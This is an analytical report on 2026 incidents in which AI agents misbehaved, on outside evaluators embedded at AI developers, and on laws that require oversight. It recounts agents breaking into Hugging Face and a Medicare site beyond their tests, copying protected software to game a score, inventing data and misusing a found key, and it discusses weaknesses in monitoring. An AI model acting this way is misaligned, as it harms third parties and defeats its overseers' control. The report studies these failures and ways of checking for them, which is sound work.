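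OpenAI's main failure in the Hugging Face case was that staff misunderstood the alert of 27 June. It came two weeks before the first break-in, when they could still have prevented it by stopping the tests. The people on call correctly identified the source, but probably thought that agents in a hacking test were supposed to look like hackers. OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible nine days after the first break-in, the shortest such delay in the table.

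Anthropic's problem was detection. At least 84 days passed between its earliest case and the review, but once the company searched its records, it found all three cases within about a day. The evidence was already in its logs, so Anthropic could have found the cases much earlier by searching them.

In the Medicare case, both detection and disclosure were slow. OpenAI may have needed time to check what the agent had done, but Anthropic notified its victims three days after finding the breaches. OpenAI also chose poorly in using a public inbox to report that its own agent had broken in. If it had telephoned a senior official, it would have known whether anyone had received the message, and the government might have acted sooner.

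Google was also slow to disclose an incident from a May test. It confirmed the incident publicly only in September, after a press report.

The type of damage affects how quickly people notice it. An AI agent at Meta exposed internal data for two hours in March, and in April an agent deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, a much smaller company. A business discovers that its database is missing as soon as someone needs it. Exposed or copied data stays where it was, so people can keep working without noticing. While repairing a breakdown, OpenAI's staff found that the agents had taken over the software store. They might have taken longer to find out if the agents had been less disruptive. A company like PocketOS may therefore gain more from backups and a limit on what its agents can delete than from a monitor that reports the deletion afterwards.

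### Who raised the alarm

In the published accounts, only Hugging Face, the victim, had an AI monitor that raised the alarm about an attack in progress. OpenAI's three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came from its security and system monitoring, not from an AI model reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI staff had noticed the earlier signs in May themselves. One company's disclosure can also prompt others to look for incidents of their own. Anthropic started looking because a competitor had published one, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Meta also disclosed real break-ins by its models during tests.

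All three of OpenAI's alerts came at weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't blame the timing for its response, and three dates could easily be a coincidence. But agents work at the same speed at weekends, when experienced colleagues may be harder to reach.

Services Australia and at least two of the organisations Anthropic's models attacked noticed nothing, even though victims have a strong reason to watch their own systems. Hugging Face, an AI company, already had AI models sorting its alerts. It then needed AI to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't tell someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so it used a model it could run on its own computers.

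OpenAI's automatic scoring of agents in training, which should also have worked as a check, sometimes rewarded them for breaking the rules. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got a high score. OpenAI found such cases when it reviewed the training records after the attack, and concluded that the rewards may have encouraged similar behaviour in the security tests.

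Staff could also have predicted some of the trouble without reading any logs. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents stuck on a task that may be impossible have more reason to look for a way round it. A company with too few reviewers could start by monitoring such tasks more closely.

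### What the companies changed

OpenAI withdrew the security test on 20 July and restricted the network its research agents could use. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July the company found and stopped another version that was still in use. An order from leadership to stop a model works only if the company knows everywhere the model is running.

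OpenAI also extended its AI monitoring to training and tests of its most capable models, and aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. The earlier figure of 99.9% coverage applied to its internal coding agents, and the company now says that this monitoring had focused on coding rather than research work such as training and tests.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitoring after studying this attack, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would detect an unfamiliar one. An alert is also useful only if it leads to action, and the alert on 27 June led to no action.

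The new rule on alerts deals with this more directly. When a severe alert reaches the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the apparent default in June, when the people on call needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also working on software to stop a test automatically if nobody answers, and says it will clarify who may pause or end an activity, which Carlucci and colleagues had found unclear in public documents.

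But false alarms are common, so pausing also interrupts harmless experiments. Suppose one severe alert in 50 is real and staff take more than 30 minutes to rule out a fifth of the false ones. For every 50 alerts, they would then interrupt about ten harmless experiments to stop one harmful one. That seems worthwhile if the harmful one might attack another company, but researchers waiting for their results may press the reviewers to decide faster. OpenAI could check for hasty decisions by counting how many dismissed alerts later turned out to be real.

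Anthropic said it would monitor its test records continuously, which would address the delay that mattered most in its case. It also said it would improve the tools for investigating those records and check its suppliers more thoroughly. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that the company added the classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test, and later paused some training and made organisational changes.

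Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also advises other companies to choose, before an attack, a capable AI model they can run themselves. The Australian government set up a taskforce to review the Medicare case, and Services Australia began considering whether to retire the site.

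### Incidents that stay private

These cases probably distort the picture of how well monitoring works. A company may never mention an incident if an AI monitor stops the agent within a minute and nobody outside the company is affected, but an attack on another organisation is much harder to keep quiet.

Suppose a developer has 100 serious incidents in a year. Its monitors stop 90 of them early and miss the other ten, of which outsiders discover four. If the developer publishes nothing, the public hears only about those four misses, and the monitors appear useless although they caught 90% of the incidents. A developer could also make its monitors look better than they are by publishing a few early catches and keeping quiet about its failures. No one can report an incident that nobody has noticed, so even the developer does not know the true number.

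In September, OpenAI set up a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour more regularly and published six new cases. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company described its earlier disclosures as ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. The company will now give priority to new kinds of misbehaviour, important changes in known kinds, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These criteria make sense for researchers, who learn little from repeated examples of the same fault. But they would leave out many routine incidents, so nobody could use the published cases to work out how often agents misbehave or how quickly staff notice.

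The six cases came from training and tests. In one, agents used an internal software store to exchange messages between training exercises that should have been separate. In another, a model found somebody's exposed access key, used it without permission and, when it couldn't get the figures it wanted, invented them. The Medicare breach wasn't among the six, although OpenAI had recorded it more than a month before and emailed Services Australia six days earlier.

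Under the new system, any employee can report a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* says that OpenAI promises to publish ready cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases may take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations. That exception covers the cases outsiders most need to know about, but publishing a security flaw before the victim has fixed it could help other attackers. A separate, short deadline for telling the victim would avoid that danger.

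The victim may also prefer to keep a breach quiet. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote in September that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. The agency had good reasons to secure its website before anything was published, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is for repairs or to avoid embarrassment.

OpenAI still decides what to publish. In CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, welcomed the new system but noted that it is still internal and voluntary. A developer can also limit what others examine. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the missed warnings of May and June. OpenAI described those warnings in its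 own report, but readers have only the company's account of why its staff didn't act.

Developers could make these comparisons fairer by publishing the total number of serious incidents, including those they stopped early. For each one, they could report how long it took, from the agent's first forbidden action, for the first alert to be raised, for someone to understand what had happened, and for those affected to be told. They could withhold technical details, and even the victim's name, without making these figures less useful.

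## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the public accounts of their own incidents. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators do their own review, with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually from a desk in its offices. AI developers first tried this in March 2026. By late November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to longer assessments, on very different terms.

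### What evaluators can't see from outside

Evaluators normally test a model over the internet before its release. They send it tasks and study the answers, which can show, for example, whether it knows how to break into a computer. They can't tell from the answers whether an agent inside the company could reach private code or whether anyone would notice, because that depends on permissions and monitors that outsiders never see.

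A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test. Charnock and colleagues, in their September 2026 study of embedded assessments, think this could be error-prone and more work than hosting outside evaluators. The developer changes its systems constantly, so it would have to keep updating the copy, and evaluators would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original.

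Working on site also makes it easier to investigate surprises. Suppose a policy requires staff to review every serious alert within an hour. An on-site evaluator can read last month's alerts, find one that waited nine hours, and ask the person who was on duty what happened. Staff may also mention worries they haven't raised with their managers. But some will be more guarded when an evaluator is in the room, or move awkward discussions to a channel she can't read.

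On-site access can be safer for the developer too. A remote evaluator needs passwords or keys that a thief could steal from her employer's network, whereas an embedded evaluator can use one of the developer's laptops in a locked room. If an incident happens while evaluators are there, they can start investigating without first negotiating a contract and learning how the systems work.

### Seven things to agree beforehand

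Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before an assessment begins. The middle column below gives an undemanding answer to each, and the last column gives their recommendation.

| Question | An undemanding answer | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do evaluators examine? | One system, such as a monitor | Agent monitoring, agents' permissions and security controls, and whether models behave as their developer intends |
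| How do they get information? | From documents the developer selects | From systems, staff and documents, with the access of an employee who does similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed number of days | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer invites them | They are always there, and investigate further after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms protect each side? | Whatever the two sides negotiate as they go | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection |
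| What does the public learn? | Nothing, or only that a review happened | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular | A named senior employee responsible for safety, then the board |

The main argument for a continuous presence is that the systems change quickly. A developer might pass a review in March, give its agents new tools in April, and have no outsider look again until September. A fixed end date also discourages evaluators from pursuing something unexpected they find in the last week. And if the developer chooses when to invite evaluators, it may pick a time when it expects a good result.

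Surprise visits, which food and drug inspectors use, would help with the last problem. They are awkward at an AI developer, which may need to vet the visitors and set up their laptops first. Evaluators who are there every day should see much of what a surprise visit would reveal, because staff can't prepare for a continuous inspection.

Charnock and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information before publication. The developer couldn't remove findings for being unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. They also discuss an *exit clause*, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But if ten companies took part and the two with the worst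 results used the clause, the public would see eight fairly reassuring reports and not know what the other two reviews found.

Escalation failed at both the FBI and OpenAI. A safety chief who receives bad findings may want to play them down, or may lack the authority to act on them if the remedy is expensive. Charnock and colleagues therefore want findings to have a second route to the board or a similar body. This works only if the board is independent of management and can order changes. They would eventually like the most serious unresolved concerns to go to a government body as well, but expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

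### Three short visits

In the first embedded assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. METR published a report on the work on 26 March 2026. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and the company fixed at least one of them within a day. Charnock and colleagues found no sign in the public report of a formal procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a weakness.

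The second visit was to investigate OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI agreed to two further visits, bringing the total to six days, and the investigators used the extra time to clarify how OpenAI had compiled the records they were reading. They also asked for a fuller set of records.

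They still couldn't question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records. In six days inside the company, they got evidence that no outsider could have had, but they didn't have enough time to read it themselves. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

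OpenAI also had the right to remove any private information from the published report, except for an agreed description of the visit's scope and terms. METR stated that, apart from any cuts noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

For the third visit, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, from 21 July to 11 August. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe unusually deep access. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, including the instructions it gives its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to know what share of agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitoring. They found weaknesses and described them to OpenAI in a 61-page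 report.

The public got a short summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two evaluators worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier reviews, the evaluators couldn't reveal on their own where it had done so. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

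The evaluators assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they were there. By October, readers couldn't tell how much of the criticism still applied. A permanent team could have tested the fixes and reported the results.

Both tests of monitoring found problems that the developers had missed, which suggests that embedded evaluators are useful. The tests don't show how thorough the evaluators were, because nobody knows how many weaknesses they missed.

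### What Anthropic did about its promise

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host outside evaluators permanently, whether or not other companies did the same. The evaluators would have desks, company laptops and about the same permissions as Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged the same day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

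The negotiations over details were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined cuts, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was cut.

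METR is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate one narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to cuts that they can challenge.

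These terms come close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend, though Anthropic's critics may most want to read the pages about its models' design. By early November, METR had published reviews of two chapters of the August risk report. It had been reviewing Anthropic's reports since 2025, so we can't yet tell from these reviews what the embedded team adds.

### What OpenAI did about its promise

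OpenAI named its first assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. There are four, and each has a subject of its own:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for signs that OpenAI's models covertly work against their developer, and to find out whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. The two sides hope to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027.
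- METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. It has also agreed in principle to test OpenAI's monitoring again, if the two can settle what the test will cover.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors will see things that outsiders normally don't, including unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. But several AI safety researchers said this wasn't what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Employees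 who aren't on an OpenAI-approved list can approach Apollo's team, but Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for such assessments yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also quotes OpenAI saying that the assessments support its commitments under the voluntary White House accord of September. The accord calls for an outside evaluator, which is much less than Altman had pledged two weeks earlier.

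The terms on conversations with employees could significantly limit what Apollo reports. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says her team ignored a serious alert in May. Apollo could look for the alert in the records and publish what it found. If she says her manager told the team not to report it, there may be no record, and Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

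The rule does protect people from accusations based on gossip. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Readers learn something from the fact that OpenAI declined to confirm five statements, even if they don't know what the statements were.

Employees must be willing to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak up or deal with outsiders. Whoever is right about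 the dismissals, employees who have heard his account may hesitate to approach an evaluator.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks each investigation is worthwhile. Like the other critics, he objects mainly that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. For example, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Even if Apollo finds no sign that models have worked against the company, it may have no reason to ask whether staff follow OpenAI's new rule to pause an activity when nobody can rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes.

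### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Developers have two main objections to embedded assessments. The first is that evaluators will learn their secrets. Evaluators can overhear a conversation about an unannounced product or pick up engineering methods that no document describes. If they later work for a competitor, they can take that knowledge with them without stealing a file.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage this. In American patent cases, for example, experts inspect a company's source code on the company's secured computers, at its lawyers' offices, and can't take copies away. AI developers can similarly limit what evaluators open, record what they do, keep them away from unrelated work and check anything they take out. They can also require a *cooling-off period*, during which an evaluator may not work for a competitor. An evaluator bound by such a rule may be less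 of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who can often resign and join a rival within days.

These measures help less when the secret is part of what evaluators need to assess. Reuters' sources say this has been a sticking point in negotiations. For instance, a new design that makes a model's written reasoning less informative affects how well an AI monitor can watch the model. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because METR's staff may also work with other developers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company says it will generally try to share such information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic decides when the stakes are high enough, but METR can tell the public what it couldn't see.

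The other objection is that an evaluator's notes may become evidence in a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court made the bank hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. This is a real risk for OpenAI, which California sued in the same week that the company announced its assessors. Inviting evaluators in may therefore create a record of a company's failings that a competitor who refused them wouldn't have to hand over.

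Contracts can reduce this risk. Evaluators can promise to warn the developer about any legal demand for their notes, where the law allows it, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. But Charnock and colleagues say developers will have to accept much of the risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would reassure nobody. Evaluators also need legal protection, because a company could sue them for trying to defeat its security unless it promises in the contract not to sue over testing within the agreed limits.

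### Inspectors at power plants and banks

Resident inspectors are a more established model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

These inspectors have powers that no AI evaluator has. Federal rules entitle a resident nuclear inspector to an office at the plant and the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath. The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down, whereas METR can only publish a report and cannot make anyone act on it.

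Both agencies get most of their money from the industries they inspect, much as factories paid their own auditors under Gujarat's old system, but the agencies' fees are compulsory. A bank that dislikes an examiner's report can't stop paying or hire a more agreeable examiner.

The longer inspectors stay, the more likely they are to see things as the company does. This is one form of *capture*, in which inspectors come to side with the company they inspect. The NRC moves its inspectors between plants to reduce this risk. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, so they have less reason to please a future employer.

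Capture can still happen. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so its owner could check for cracks. The agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money, though the agency's chairman disputed this. Moving the resident inspectors to another plant wouldn't have helped, because their superiors made the decision.

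Banking has a similar example. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised banks. In 2009 he described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. These two cases show that legal powers and a public salary don't prevent capture, but two cases are too few to show how common it is.

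AI evaluators may be more exposed. Their profession is small, many of them know the people they assess, and some will want jobs at the same companies. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, but admit there may not be enough qualified people. They also think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, so they put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest.

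Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners but admits that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

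### Who pays the evaluators

The question of who checks the monitors also applies to METR. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for assessing risks, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

That much money makes METR less dependent on gifts from developers. METR could, for example, pay for the computing credits it used to analyse the Hugging Face attack. But only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

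Other evaluators have closer ties to the developers they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic first chose Accenture and will pay it directly for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had already argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Clubic reports that Anthropic itself listed independence, including financial independence, among its requirements for evaluators. Reuters describes Faculty's access so far as more limited than METR's.

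thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. The work may still be just as useful to OpenAI, but the public should probably treat it as technical help rather than an independent check.

### Who can send them home

An evaluator who refuses payment can still lose access. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's August report, *brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, argued that the report wasn't independent because OpenAI could cut what it disliked and refuse to work with METR again. The second objection applies even where a developer has no veto. Anthropic, for example, can't stop METR from publishing a damaging report, but no law obliges it to host METR afterwards.

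OpenAI's assessors have a more immediate reason to stay on good terms with the company, because OpenAI will decide what happens after Transluce's six-week visit and Apollo's four-month one. Even an honest evaluator might describe a weakness as "moderate" when she would have called it "serious" at a company she never expected to visit again. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and developers as lopsided, partly because no common rules exist.

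A developer could make it harder for itself to dismiss outside evaluators by signing a contract for several years and promising to publish its reasons if it ended the contract early. Ending it early would then bring bad publicity. Companies that dislike publicity might not sign, which is one argument for making outside audits compulsory.

### Who checks their work and their security

Evaluators also hold sensitive information that attackers would want to steal. On 31 August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and attackers later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

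The stolen key was for models that anyone can pay to use, so the loss was much less serious than the theft of an unreleased model would have been. METR deserves some credit for telling people. But outsiders have only METR's account of what the attackers reached, just as they have only the company's account when OpenAI or Anthropic reports an incident. The incidents give developers a fair reason to insist on company laptops and locked rooms, as long as they don't use security as an excuse to decide what evaluators may conclude.

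Precautions against leaks can make it harder to check the evaluators' judgement. Charnock et al. suggest that an embedded team's colleagues outside the developer should review its findings from time to time, in case the team has grown too sympathetic to its hosts. But METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation, and according to Clubic, even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see what the team is doing. Those researchers could review the team's conclusions, but perhaps not the evidence behind them.

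Good evaluators can also be wrong. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model will behave in other settings. Working inside the company lets an evaluator see more, including records of agents' ordinary work, but it doesn't solve that problem.

Repeat checks like those in Gujarat would help to catch mistakes, but OpenAI has given its four assessors mostly different subjects, so their results will be hard to compare. OpenAI could ask Transluce to repeat a small part of Apollo's work without seeing Apollo's answer. For example, both could read the same 200 records of agents' sessions and mark those in which an agent tried to get round a safeguard. If Apollo marked three and Transluce marked eleven, readers would learn how much the findings depend on which assessor reads the records.

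## Laws and accords that require outside checks and protect staff who report

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let outside evaluators in, and either company could end the arrangement. A law can require outside checks and protect employees who report something the evaluators never saw. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws covering the most capable AI models. Most of these laws still leave developers to examine themselves and report what they find.

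### Quarterly summaries in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on companies that earn over $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's own oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use.

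New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly identical provisions. Kwon and Casper, whose January 2026 paper compares these laws, point out one useful addition. Developers must register with New York's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, so officials will at least have a list of the companies they regulate, which California lacks.

Neither state sends anyone to check whether the summaries are accurate. However, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The smallest company subject to these duties earns that much in under 18 hours, so the publicity of a lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

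Both states also require developers to report serious incidents, but California defines these narrowly. Three of its four kinds involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare site injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report them under SB 53. A state can still sue over such incidents. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

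### When the company decides what counts

Kwon and Casper argue that lawmakers have borrowed rules that were designed for products on sale and fit internal use badly. For example, both states' laws require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. A developer might give a model to 50 engineers for a month, then to 500, without deciding that the use had become extensive.

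The laws are also written as if a model stays much the same between reviews. Many small changes may add up to a large one, but the company decides which changes are big enough to disclose and may judge each one too small. The next quarterly summary should reflect the overall change, but regulators get only the summary, not the test results behind it.

A regulator with the power to demand more information still can't request the test results of an unreleased model without knowing that the model exists. New York's register will list the companies to ask, but not which models they run or how capable those models are.

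Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without endorsing any. A law could apply to any system that does work the company relies on, can reach sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls it. This targets the right systems, but regulators would depend on the company to describe them honestly. A law could instead apply once a company has used a fixed amount of computing to run a model. That is easier to verify, but it might cover a harmless program that summarises millions of documents and miss a dangerous one that runs for only an hour.

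They also consider tougher penalties, such as fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing products until internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their systems can do. All of these penalties depend on someone discovering the violation.

### Human oversight and the European code

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that decide who gets a loan or a job interview. A company that uses such a system must assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. The provider must design the system so that they can understand its output, overrule that output and stop the system. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces, two people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

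The EU has postponed these duties until at least December 2027. They will matter more to a bank with a lending agent than to an AI developer with a coding agent, because ordinary coding isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The overseers work for the company, so the duties don't provide an outside check on it.

Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. These rules apply once a company puts a model on the market. They arguably extend to a model that never leaves the company, because the Act treats a model as on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the company's own use. Kwon and Casper therefore think the rules cover most models used for real work inside companies in the EU, though this reading is untested. They don't think a company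 could avoid the rules by calling the work research, because the exemption is for systems built solely for science, and speeding up the development of a commercial model shouldn't qualify.

Companies that sign the Code promise to manage serious risks throughout a model's life and to reassess a model when its abilities change materially, such as when it gains new tools. The developer decides which changes are material. The Code generally calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. For a model used only in-house, though, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's procedures.

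| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | No fixed schedule |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
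| Protection for staff who report | For staff who handle serious safety risks | None in the Act | The EU's general whistleblower law |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Audits in Illinois and a register of auditors in California

SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require an outside audit, but Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent one every year from 2028. The developers hire the auditor themselves, as Gujarat's factories once did, and yearly audits are infrequent for companies whose systems change constantly.

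A register of auditors is the closest these laws come to checking the auditors themselves. California legislators proposed one in a bill, AB 1405. Its 2025 text required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before certain audits, and allowed the public to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an article by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, says California enacted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors.

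A register of auditors would let a developer's board or a journalist find out whether anyone had complained about an auditor before, but it would do much less to show whether the auditor's findings are true. In Gujarat, certificates and the power to strike off auditors did little while hardly anyone repeated their measurements. An agency that only keeps a list has the same weakness. It would need people who can redo part of an audit, or at least regular complaints from staff who saw the auditor skip something.

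### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal law that requires such audits. Instead, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's new name for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of checks:

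- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls and monitoring.
- An independent committee of the company's board reads the reports of both the internal team and the auditor.

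*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, adds that the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems that reports uncover. This lets bad news reach directors even when managers might prefer to hide it. But the committee is also the last step in the chain, and directors can find it hard to overrule a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

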